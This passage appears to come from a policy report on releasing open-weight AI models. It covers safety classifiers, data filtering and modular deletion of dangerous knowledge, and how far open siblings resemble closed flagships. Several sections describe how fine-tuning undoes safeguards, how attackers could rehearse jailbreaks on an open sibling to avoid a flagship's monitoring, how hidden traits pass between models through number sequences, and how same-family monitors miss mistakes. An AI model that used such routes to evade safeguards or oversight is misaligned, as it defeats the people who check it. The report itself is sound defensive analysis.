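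The developer of the best open model is in that position, because its own decision determines g. When Zhipu finished GLM-5.3, no open model matched it at hacking. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Zhipu, the company first gave access to vetted security partners, then offered the model more widely through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders time, because nobody could download a model that good at hacking while Zhipu waited. A later developer with an equal model could not have given them that time by waiting.

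Companies can also agree to hold back a model on the condition that others do too. This could work when two developers would each release a model because they expect the other to. The agreement fails if a third developer releases one, but it removes the first two's excuse that the other was going to release anyway.

The other reply is that an open model can bring benefits even if it only matches what is already available. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a wider choice of models reduces the chance that one flaw causes failures everywhere. Security holes in Intel and ARM-based processors, for example, put a large share of the world's computers at risk. A new model can also give companies an alternative to a foreign supplier. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports that Meta presented Muse Spark Open as matching, and sometimes beating,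 similar Chinese models. Lambert writes that before Muse Spark Open and Beam, American open models were largely irrelevant to anyone who needed the best performance.

Most of these benefits depend on people choosing the new model. A bank that would never have used a Chinese model benefits when an American one is released, and so may a careless or malicious user who would not have bothered with the Chinese one. A company that counts new users as a benefit of its release also has to include them in its risk estimate.

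## Open models that are built to do less

A developer that wants to publish a current model can restrict it to a narrow task instead of making it perform worse. OpenAI released no open-weight language model between 2019 and 2025, but in September 2022 it published Whisper, which was among the best models for turning recorded speech into text. OpenAI had little reason to wait until Whisper was out of date, because someone could misuse it to search secretly recorded calls, for instance, but not to plan an attack on a power grid.

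A model's narrow scope is a good reason to publish it only if its one task is fairly harmless and it can't easily learn others. Some narrow models fail the first condition. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for security flaws. Attackers can use these models to find flaws to exploit, even though defenders can also use them to make repairs.

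### Safety filters anyone can download

Many of the narrow models that large developers have released openly are safety classifiers, which label text or images as acceptable or not. Meta published the first Llama Guard in December 2023. It reads a conversation and answers "safe" or "unsafe", with a code for the type of harm. Google followed in July 2024 with ShieldGemma, which estimates how likely a text is to be sexually explicit, dangerous, hateful or harassing. Both companies trained their classifiers on a fixed list of harms.

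OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, labels content according to any policy the user writes. For example, a gaming forum might forbid posts that sell cheating software but allow players to complain about cheaters. The forum sends the model this rule, with definitions and examples, along with each post. The model writes out its reasoning about how the rule applies, then labels the post. The forum can change the rule by editing the text, without retraining the model, and moderators can read the reasoning behind a decision they doubt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for platforms that have too few examples to train a separate classifier for each risk.

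OpenAI tested the model by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version scored 46.3 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b, the general model it came from, and 43.2 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning. Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI keeps for internal use, scored 52.2 percent, so the company keeps a stronger filter closed, as it does with its general models.

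Reasoning about every post is slow and takes a lot of computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner should read. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of the company's total computing in recent launches. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks.

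Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, also reads a written policy but does not reason before answering. The user asks whether the content breaks the policy, and the model returns the probability that the answer is yes. It handles images as well as text, has 3 billion parameters and runs on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Skipping the reasoning makes it faster, but The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports that it did worse than two models that reason first on policies unlike those in its training.

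Small platforms gain the most from these releases, since they can't afford to build their own filters. They can also check private messages without sending them to another company. People who post banned content can't switch the filter off, because the platform runs it. This makes a filter more useful on a public forum than when it is shipped with an open model, whose user can leave the filter out.

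### A filter that OpenAI did not publish

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones, but did not publish its weights. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers the classifier free through its API, but only to organisations it has vetted. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that, to gain approval, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. ROOST is a non-profit that builds free safety tools for online platforms, and its review software meets both requirements.

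People can download Mistral's Shieldstral, but *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* confirms that they can't use it through a Mistral API.

Publishing a filter lets the people it is meant to stop practise on a private copy. Suppose a filter misses one in 200 altered versions of a banned post. A spammer who tests versions on the live site may lose the account after five blocked attempts, and the chance of getting one through in five tries is only 2.5 percent. With a downloaded copy, the spammer can test 1,000 versions unnoticed, and the chance that at least one passes is above 99 percent.

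Filters that read a policy are less exposed to this. The spammer can download gpt-oss-safeguard but doesn't have the forum's written rules, which the forum can change quickly. A trick that confuses the model, such as unusual spelling, may still work under any policy. A platform can tolerate some spam getting through, but each image of child abuse that gets through does much more harm, and a downloaded classifier could also help someone search for such images.

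Withholding the weights makes it harder for outsiders to check the filter, and they have few other ways to check it. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so researchers can't collect a set and test a classifier on it. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have relied on a very small number of classifiers whose makers disclosed little about how well they worked. They welcome OpenAI's publication of a model card with test results as a first for the field.

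In one test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its old one while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would be nearly twice as likely to be right (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9), so reviewers would look at thousands fewer innocent family photographs. Outsiders can learn this without the weights, but they have to trust OpenAI's figures.

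### Testing whether a model is really narrow

A model released as a classifier may still be able to do much more, depending on how its developer made it. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning gpt-oss, and the classifier kept the original model's general abilities. OpenAI advises against using it as a chatbot, but anyone who does will get roughly the same performance as from the original. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, the larger safeguard model averaged 80.9 at its highest reasoning setting, and gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3.

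OpenAI did not claim otherwise. It tested how the safeguard models behave in conversation because it expected some people to use them that way. It had added no biology or hacking data when fine-tuning them, and concluded that the results of its earlier attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous applied to them too. This is a sound argument for the release, but it doesn't depend on the models' narrow purpose and would apply equally to a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to write poetry.

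Removing a model's ability to write text doesn't necessarily make it narrow either. Mistral built Shieldstral on a small general model, Ministral 3, which chooses each next token from 131,072 options. *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a conversion for Apple devices, keeps only the outputs for "yes" and "no". It can't write a sentence, but it still has the layers that process language, and a programmer could attach a new output layer and train it to write again. That hardly matters here, because Mistral has already published Ministral 3, which can't do very much with 3 billion parameters.

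OpenAI trained Whisper only on speech and matching text. Someone could retrain it for a new language or perhaps to recognise bird calls. Teaching it to hack would mean teaching it programming almost from scratch, so starting from a language model would make more sense.

A developer can measure the difference by retraining the narrow model on a job outside its scope, using a modest amount of data and computing that an outsider could afford. It would give the same retraining to a general model of the same size and to a blank one that has learned nothing. If the three then score N, G and B on the new job, the share of general ability that the narrow model still has is

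(N − B) ÷ (G − B).

Suppose the job is programming, and after retraining the general model scores 60 and the blank one scores 5. A classifier built on a general model might score 55, which closes a 0.91 share of the gap between those two scores. One trained only to label text might score 8, for a share of about 0.05. The first classifier is called narrow, but it can be retrained to program almost as well as the general model. The retraining budget has to be well below the cost of building a general model from scratch, since with unlimited training even the blank model would learn to program.

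This test doesn't replace a check of the job itself. Even if Antares could only find security flaws, it could still be useful to an attacker. A filter for text about biological weapons needs particular care, because it may have learned from the most dangerous passages in order to recognise them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also publish a general model that lacks one body of knowledge. The developer has to plan this before training, because removing knowledge from a finished model works badly. "Unlearning" methods retrain a model to stop using what it knows about a topic, but according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning defeat current methods.

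*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternative by training models that differed only in which documents they had seen. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages, with more scientific text in the last 50 billion. To build a filter, the team had another language model list terms typical of about 24,000 biology papers that could be relevant to weapons. The filter flagged every document with at least two of these terms.

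The strict filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 percent in the final one. The milder filter used a small classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the final phase and restored those classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

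The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test on which Muse Glimmer scored 86.5. A model can score well on it without knowing much, because picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right, when guessing should get 25. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately, so it can't compare them. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives the scores.

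| Model | Multiple choice, easily guessed questions removed | Answers judged separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Milder filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 |

Filtering barely reduced the models' general knowledge. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. The effect was smaller on multiple choice, where they kept half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down on dangerous topics, did better than filtering on multiple choice but worse on the harder version.

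Filtering held up much better under fine-tuning than circuit breaking did. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the biology papers. The filtered models learned some of the material but stayed below the unfiltered model. The model with circuit breaking soon returned to the unfiltered model's level, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo its protection. The filtered models learned nothing about weapons from the same articles, so a company that adapts a filtered model for a harmless purpose doesn't weaken its protection.

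The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and an attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data would be harder to obtain. WMDP's makers spent more than $200,000 on question sets and collections of papers that cover only harmless stand-ins for the dangerous knowledge. EleutherAI, the research group that took part in the study, claims resistance to tampering but not immunity in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, and expects that enough high-quality data would defeat the filter.

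The unfiltered model was also weak, because the team stopped training once it could answer half of the original test. This makes the study a poor guide to how a much stronger model would behave. Casper and colleagues note that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. Large models can sometimes work out a fact from hints scattered across harmless documents. Casper and colleagues also cite OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss as a case where the method was ineffective. OpenAI's filter may have been worse, but outsiders can't tell, because companies publish almost nothing about what they remove. EleutherAI attributes this secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

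### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces a single model with a fixed gap in its knowledge, so a company that wanted to publish a model without virology and sell one with it to vaccine laboratories would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both from one training run. AE Studio, a technology company, did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

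Their method, called GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive topic to every layer of the network. The layer's output is then

core + s₁ × (virology module) + s₂ × (cybersecurity module) + …

where each s is a switch set to 1 or 0. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result, but the core learns only part of the time, about half in the main experiment. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, and the developer can delete it before publishing the rest. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible models.

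The team measured knowledge by comparing each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A model scores 0.5 on virology if it predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. Even a model that has never seen a topic scores well above zero, because predicting any text mostly depends on knowing ordinary language. In a first test on children's stories, a model with one topic switched off scored 0.61 on that topic, close to the 0.65 of a model trained without it.

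The main test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the model's general ability stayed close to the ordinary model's.

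GRAM did much better than filtering when the team removed the labels from half of the training data. The filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, while GRAM scored 0.60. A filter misses unlabelled virology text, and the whole model learns from it. The team thinks GRAM's virology module has already specialised by then and absorbs most of the knowledge in that text. This could matter a lot in practice, because no developer can label trillions of tokens without mistakes.

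The evidence that attackers can't restore a deleted module is weaker. The team retrained its models on about 0.5 million tokens from each subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. It expects that more data would recover some of the lost ability.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size once they deleted the virology module. But the larger models still knew more virology than the smaller ones after the deletion. A developer with an absolute threshold for danger needs to know how much a model can still do, which the gap from an ordinary model doesn't measure.

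Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never use it. The tests measured how well models predict text, and nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Amodei still cited the work as a possible way to make open-weight models safer in the July statement that Anthropic published.

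### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues also measured how well a filtered model can use dangerous information in its prompt. They prepared 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but scored almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no defence worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

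O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without the model. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the reader can't understand the paper or has to combine twenty of them, because a capable model could explain or combine them. One skilled person could also collect the papers and share them, so that others only have to give them to the model.

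The GRAM study also suggests that knowledge left out of a model can be added later. Roland and colleagues took a model that had seen none of the four sensitive subjects and trained a small add-on for each, using the same 40 million or so tokens per subject mixed with general text. With an add-on, the model did about as well on that subject as one trained on it from the start. The team meant this as another way for developers to control access, but an outsider who has the texts could make such an add-on for a filtered open model and publish it. The virology texts came from Europe PMC, an online library of biomedical papers. The models were small, and predicting the text of virology papers is far from making a virus. Still, leaving out knowledge protects best when the missing texts are hard to find, such as unpublished laboratory methods.

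### Skills that can't be cut out

Filtering has worked best on specialised knowledge, such as weapons biology. The studies that Casper and colleagues review found that filtering does little to stop a model from being abusive or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour needs no precise knowledge. A model can learn to insult people from almost any large collection of text.

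Hacking is the hardest case for open releases. Finding a flaw to repair it takes nearly the same skill as finding it to attack, and both depend on understanding code. Casper and colleagues list how to separate the defensive skill from the offensive one as an open question. GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't settle it, because the team trained the module on security research papers while the core kept learning from ordinary code. Deleting the module removes what it learned from the papers but leaves most of the programming skill. That skill may be very useful to an attacker, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still strong at hacking after the company cut its hacking data.

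Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. A developer can leave weapons biology out of an open model and disappoint only a few specialists, but leaving out enough programming to make the model useless for hacking would give most people who download open models for work no reason to want it.

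## Open siblings as stand-ins for closed flagships

An open model too weak to help an attacker directly may still make a closed one less secure. People who use a closed flagship see only its answers, and the developer can watch what they try. Someone who downloads an open sibling can follow every step of its calculations and repeat an experiment thousands of times unobserved. If the two models are similar enough, what this person learns about the sibling may also be true of the flagship. Safety researchers outside the company can use the same similarity to study the flagship.

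### What siblings share

Siblings may have learned from the same training data or the same teacher model, and they may have started from the same weights. They may also share an architecture (the layout of the network) or a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

Google's Gemma 4 uses Gemini's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. Gemma 3 used Gemini 2.0's tokenizer and also learned from a teacher model. For each token of training text, Google sampled 256 possible next tokens and trained Gemma 3 on the probabilities the teacher assigned to them, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

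OpenAI gave gpt-oss an extended version of the tokenizer used in GPT-4o and o4-mini. It also reused GPT-4o's filters for dangerous training data and used techniques similar to o3's to teach the model to reason. OpenAI credits those techniques with giving gpt-oss a personality like ChatGPT's.

Some of Meta's models are more closely related than models that share only a tokenizer. A shared tokenizer reveals little more than how the flagship divides up text. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, and Muse Spark Open has the same base model as the closed version 1.3. Two models with the same base began their final training from identical weights, so both probably have the habits the base had already learned.

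### Similar training, similar mistakes

Outsiders can compare two models by their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an argument from image recognition that models which work alike internally tend to fail on the same questions. The comparison has to allow for chance. Two unrelated models that each get 90 percent of questions right will both be right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent, so their results match on 82 percent of questions anyway. A standard measure of the remaining similarity is

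(observed match − chance match) ÷ (1 − chance match).

If the two models match on 91 percent of questions, the result is 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to include which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as they improve.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Coming from the same company raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. In a second set of 71 models, two related Llama models agreed on 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

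Accuracy mattered more than a shared developer in that second set, which includes many commercial models. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often, compared with 2.2 points for two models from the same developer. The best models may therefore resemble each other even when rival companies built them.

### Whether weaknesses transfer

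Three claims about transfer are easy to confuse. The first is that a weakness found in one model can sometimes be exploited in another, and the second is that this happens more often when the models are related. The third claim, that the weakness can still be exploited in a current flagship behind its developer's filters and monitoring, is much stronger.

The maker of the invented Heron models could test all three. Suppose its testers collect 200 inputs that make Heron 2 Small misbehave and 200 that do the same to an unrelated open model, then try all 400 on Heron 2 with its outer safeguards off. Twenty of the inputs from the unrelated model work, so weaknesses do transfer. Sixty of those from Heron 2 Small work, so weaknesses transfer three times as often within the family. When the testers send those 60 through the public service, only three work.

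There is good evidence that weaknesses can transfer between models. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. The same altered photograph often fooled other classifiers, including some trained on different pictures. However, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that text-based weaknesses transfer well between models that handle both text and images, but image-based ones do not.

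The evidence that related models share more weaknesses is less direct. Kim and colleagues studied wrong answers to ordinary test questions, and a model can fail a chemistry question for reasons unrelated to its safeguards. Experiments on hidden traits give better evidence that it matters whether models are related, although they don't measure attacks either.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. After training only on these numbers, a student model that started from the same model as the teacher often named the owl as its favourite animal. Students that started from different weights did not pick up the preference.

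Their mathematical explanation depends on the shared start. In simplified form, suppose both models begin with weights w, and the teacher's training has changed its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on any text then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to match those outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

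Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the text is about. If the two models start from different weights, the student has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds.

Some later experiments also found no transfer between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass on preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen models, and failed in both directions. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill by training a Qwen model to count letters, then training a fresh copy of Qwen on that model's answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions. In the stronger version, the copy's letter-counting accuracy rose from about 27 to 60 percent. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5 percent, while a control scored 9.3.

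Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They varied what small teacher and student models had in common, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the target animal, and the typical increase in that probability when it was.

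| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

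Hidden traits can pass between unrelated models, but much more weakly than between related ones. The strongest cross-model results for Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Among OLMo models, traits passed slightly more strongly to students that shared only the teacher's training data than to those that shared only its starting weights.

The family advantage disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, as Gemma 3 did, instead of its finished text. Every student among the small Pythia models acquired the preference, and those taught by a copy of themselves had no consistent advantage. In a wider test, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the preference was less well hidden, because the teacher's probabilities covered animal names even when the text never mentioned animals. When Tang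 and colleagues left those names out of the training, transfer fell sharply, and almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. A developer that distils an open model from its flagship could still release some of the flagship's unwanted tendencies with it, even after checking the training text.

Researchers disagree about how easily this happens in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, and it often depended on the exact opening instruction. One student named wolves 50 percent of the time when given the instruction used in its training and 13 percent without it, close to the original model's 9 percent.

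In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) retested this with training settings tuned for each add-on size. Training the smallest add-on on about 26,000 number sequences led a student model to name cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when all its weights were trained. But training all the weights on far more data also passed on the trait, so the effect is not confined to add-ons.

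Hidden traits could also pass from an open model to a closed one. People may alter copies of Muse Spark Open and post their output online, where Meta could collect it to train a model with the same base. The experiments trained students on thousands of examples from a single teacher, so a few such pages among trillions of tokens might have no effect, but Meta still has a reason to check because the models share a base.

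### Reaching a guarded flagship

Studies of shared mistakes and hidden traits don't show whether an attack would get past a flagship's safeguards. An attacker also can't use the open sibling to practice against the flagship's monitoring, or against its filters unless the developer has published those too.

An open sibling could still help an attacker by cutting the number of attempts needed on the closed flagship. Someone who has narrowed a thousand ideas to ten is less likely to get caught than someone who tries them all on the live service. How much this helps depends on what share of weaknesses transfer and how quickly the developer notices attacks. Outsiders can't easily measure either, and an old success against a lightly protected model is poor evidence about a current flagship.

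### Using siblings for safety research

AISI points out that some safety research, including part of its own Model Transparency team's work, requires access to a model's weights. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that open weights let many more people test a model for faults.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides tools for this kind of work on every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature appears to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. Researchers can use the tools to study how a model refuses a request, or whether its written reasoning matches its internal computation. Building them required storing about 110 petabytes of data, far more than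 most university groups could handle. Researchers had already used the first version, for Gemma 2, to study false answers and to find secret information held in a model.

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly so that outsiders could study its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Developers can look for misbehaviour in this reasoning, but it is less reliable if they have trained the model to make it look good. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that the company did not directly train the chain of thought in this way, as has been its practice since its first reasoning model. In one example, OpenAI told gpt-oss-120b never to use the number 5 in any form, then asked it to count to 5. The model repeatedly wrote the number in its reasoning but avoided it in its answer, which ended at "about 4.9".

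Such findings are more likely to apply to the flagship if the two models are similar in the relevant respect. OpenAI trained gpt-oss and o3 to reason in similar ways, so a monitoring method that works on one is worth trying on the other. It may work less well on GPT-6, which is newer and much more capable. Findings about internal details are harder to transfer. A feature that researchers find in Gemma 3 won't be in the same place in Gemini, though Kim and colleagues cite work suggesting that some internal representations can be translated between models.

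Research on siblings can also fall behind the flagships. Google released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying Gemma 3, nine months after the model itself, and Gemma 4 followed less than four months later. By December 2026, anyone using the tools to learn about Google's flagship, Gemini 4, was studying a 27-billion-parameter model from early 2025. Researchers don't face this problem when the flagship itself is open. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as a release that allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

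Attackers don't need the sibling to resemble the flagship as closely as researchers do. An attacker can try weaknesses found in the sibling on the flagship, and needs only one to work. A researcher who finds a general pattern in the sibling usually wants to know whether it holds throughout the flagship, but can't look inside the flagship to check. If only 5 percent of findings carried over, that might be enough for the attacker, but the researcher would have learned very little. The developer could reduce this imbalance by repeating important outside experiments on the flagship and publishing the results.

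### What a developer can do

A developer can train its open and closed models separately, with different starting weights and data, and not distill one from the other. This should reduce how much people can learn about the closed model from the open one, but it also makes the open model less useful to safety researchers and gives up distillation, an inexpensive way to improve a small model. The models will still be somewhat similar, because accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when they are trained separately.

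A model's name and maker are also unreliable guides to how separate it is from another model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Before releasing an open model, a developer could measure how closely its mistakes match the flagship's.

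A delay helps if the flagship changes in the meantime. Meta waited 71 days to publish Muse Spark 1.2, but version 1.3 still had the same base. To separate the open model from the flagship, Meta would have had to wait until its closed product ran on a new base. Waiting that long also makes the open model less useful for studying the flagship.

A developer keeps more of the benefit if it tests its flagship for the weaknesses found in the open sibling. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in the models and promised to publish a set of tests based on the confirmed findings. A developer can run such tests on its closed models and fix those that fail.

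The developer should also consider which model does the monitoring. Goel and colleagues used Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model to grade other models' written answers. It graded 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A monitor from the flagship's family may similarly miss the flagship's mistakes. If the open sibling belongs to that family too, anyone who downloads it can study a model related to both the flagship and its monitor.

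## How software, patents and defence handle delayed disclosure

Software companies, patent offices and governments were releasing technology after a delay long before AI developers did. They delay release to protect income, to give people time to repair a fault, or to stop others building a weapon. The reason usually determines what triggers the release, how long people wait and what stays secret, so an AI developer who borrows one of these rules needs to know what it was for.

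### Old game engines

id Software, the studio behind the shooting games Doom and Quake, made its money from new game engines and gave away the code of old ones. An engine is the program that draws a game's world and moves things around in it. id released Doom's code in December 1997, four years after the game came out. Quake III Arena was nearly six years old when id released its code, according to Linux.com's *Quake III Source released under GPL*, and Doom 3 was seven.

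id did not set these delays in advance. It released an engine's code once it had launched the next engine, as Opensource.com's *How we almost lost Doom 3 and id for good* explains. Musk later proposed the same kind of rule for Grok, and in both cases the wait depended on how fast the company worked. Weber (2011), in *id Software to release Doom 3 source code*, reports that id's technical director, John Carmack, promised the Doom 3 code after the launch of the studio's next game, Rage. The newest engine would have to wait until id stopped using it for official games, which Carmack guessed could take ten years.

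id kept the art, levels and sounds. In a note published with the code, id Software's *DOOM source code* (1997), Carmack told readers that they still needed the data from a real copy of Doom, which they could buy in a shop. He left out the DOS version because it contained another company's sound library. Before id released the Doom 3 code, he rewrote a method of drawing shadows that Creative Labs had patented, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *id Software releases Doom 3 source code*. All of these omissions protected somebody's property. Nobody at id had to ask whether an old game engine could hurt anyone.

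### Licences with a date in them

*Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024), published by the Open Source Initiative, surveys companies that plan from the start to sell software first and open it later. It excludes studios like id, which usually made no public commitment to a schedule. The survey found that companies open their software after a set period, after an event such as the next version, or when they meet a condition such as finding enough funding. Most now use a set period. Promises that depend on a condition are the least reliable, since the company may never meet it.

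An early agreement covering Qt, a set of software components, was stronger than anything Musk or Meta has offered. KDE, a free desktop for Linux computers, depended on Qt, which was owned by a company called Trolltech. KDE's supporters worried about relying on one firm, so a KDE non-profit signed contracts with Trolltech and later owners of Qt. The owner had to release each version openly within 12 months of selling it. If Trolltech largely stopped developing Qt for more than a year, the non-profit could publish it under a permissive licence. The non-profit never had to do so, but it had a contract it could enforce, which people waiting for Grok 3 do not have.

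The Business Source License includes the promise of later release in the licence itself. The database company MariaDB wrote it in 2016, and other companies have since adopted it. Anyone can read, copy and change the code from the first day, but using it to run a business may require a paid licence. Under SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1*, each version automatically becomes open source on a date the owner chooses or on the fourth anniversary of its publication, whichever comes first. The owner can't revoke this for copies it has already distributed. By contrast, id had the Doom 3 code ready at the start of November 2011 but then had to wait for its parent company's lawyers.

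Schoen and colleagues list sixteen well-known projects that use the licence. Half chose a four-year delay, and four projects chose three years. One database project chose five years, but the licence's standard text limits the delay to four.

Sentry, a company that sells error-tracking software, replaced its earlier licence with its own Functional Source License in November 2023. The new licence makes each version open source after two years. Fair Source's *FSL* explains the shorter delay by saying that "four years is too long". Sentry chose two years to protect a company from competitors while keeping pressure on it to innovate. The shorter delay also gives users some protection if the company neglects the product.

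Companies use both licences mainly to stop a competitor, often a cloud provider, from selling their software as a service without having paid to develop it. Meta's revenue threshold for Muse Spark Open has the same purpose. Only one of the motives that Schoen and colleagues describe involves possible harm. Some new projects keep their code closed at first because their owners fear that outsiders might spot security holes and use them to harm the program's users. The remedy is to check the code before publishing it.

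The survey by Schoen and colleagues also found that delays suit fast-moving software best, because customers will pay for the latest features. If a year-old version is good enough for most people, the delay protects little income. The makers of Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents, used to open each version after about a year, but gave up this practice in 2006 because the delay made little difference to what companies would pay. AI models improve much faster than databases, so a developer could protect most of its sales by waiting a few months. Meta's 71-day delay for Muse Spark 1.2 would make sense for that reason alone.

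A company that adopts one of these licences can't withdraw what it has already opened. In August 2023, HashiCorp moved Terraform, a popular tool for managing servers, to the Business Source License. Some users continued the last open version as a separate project, OpenTofu, with sponsorship from several companies. Similarly, if Alibaba closed its whole Qwen line, other developers could keep training the models it has already published.

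### Patents

A patent application has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. Most patent offices publish the application 18 months after the first filing, and a patent normally expires 20 years after filing. So for up to 18 and a half years, anyone can read how the invention works but needs the owner's permission to use it.

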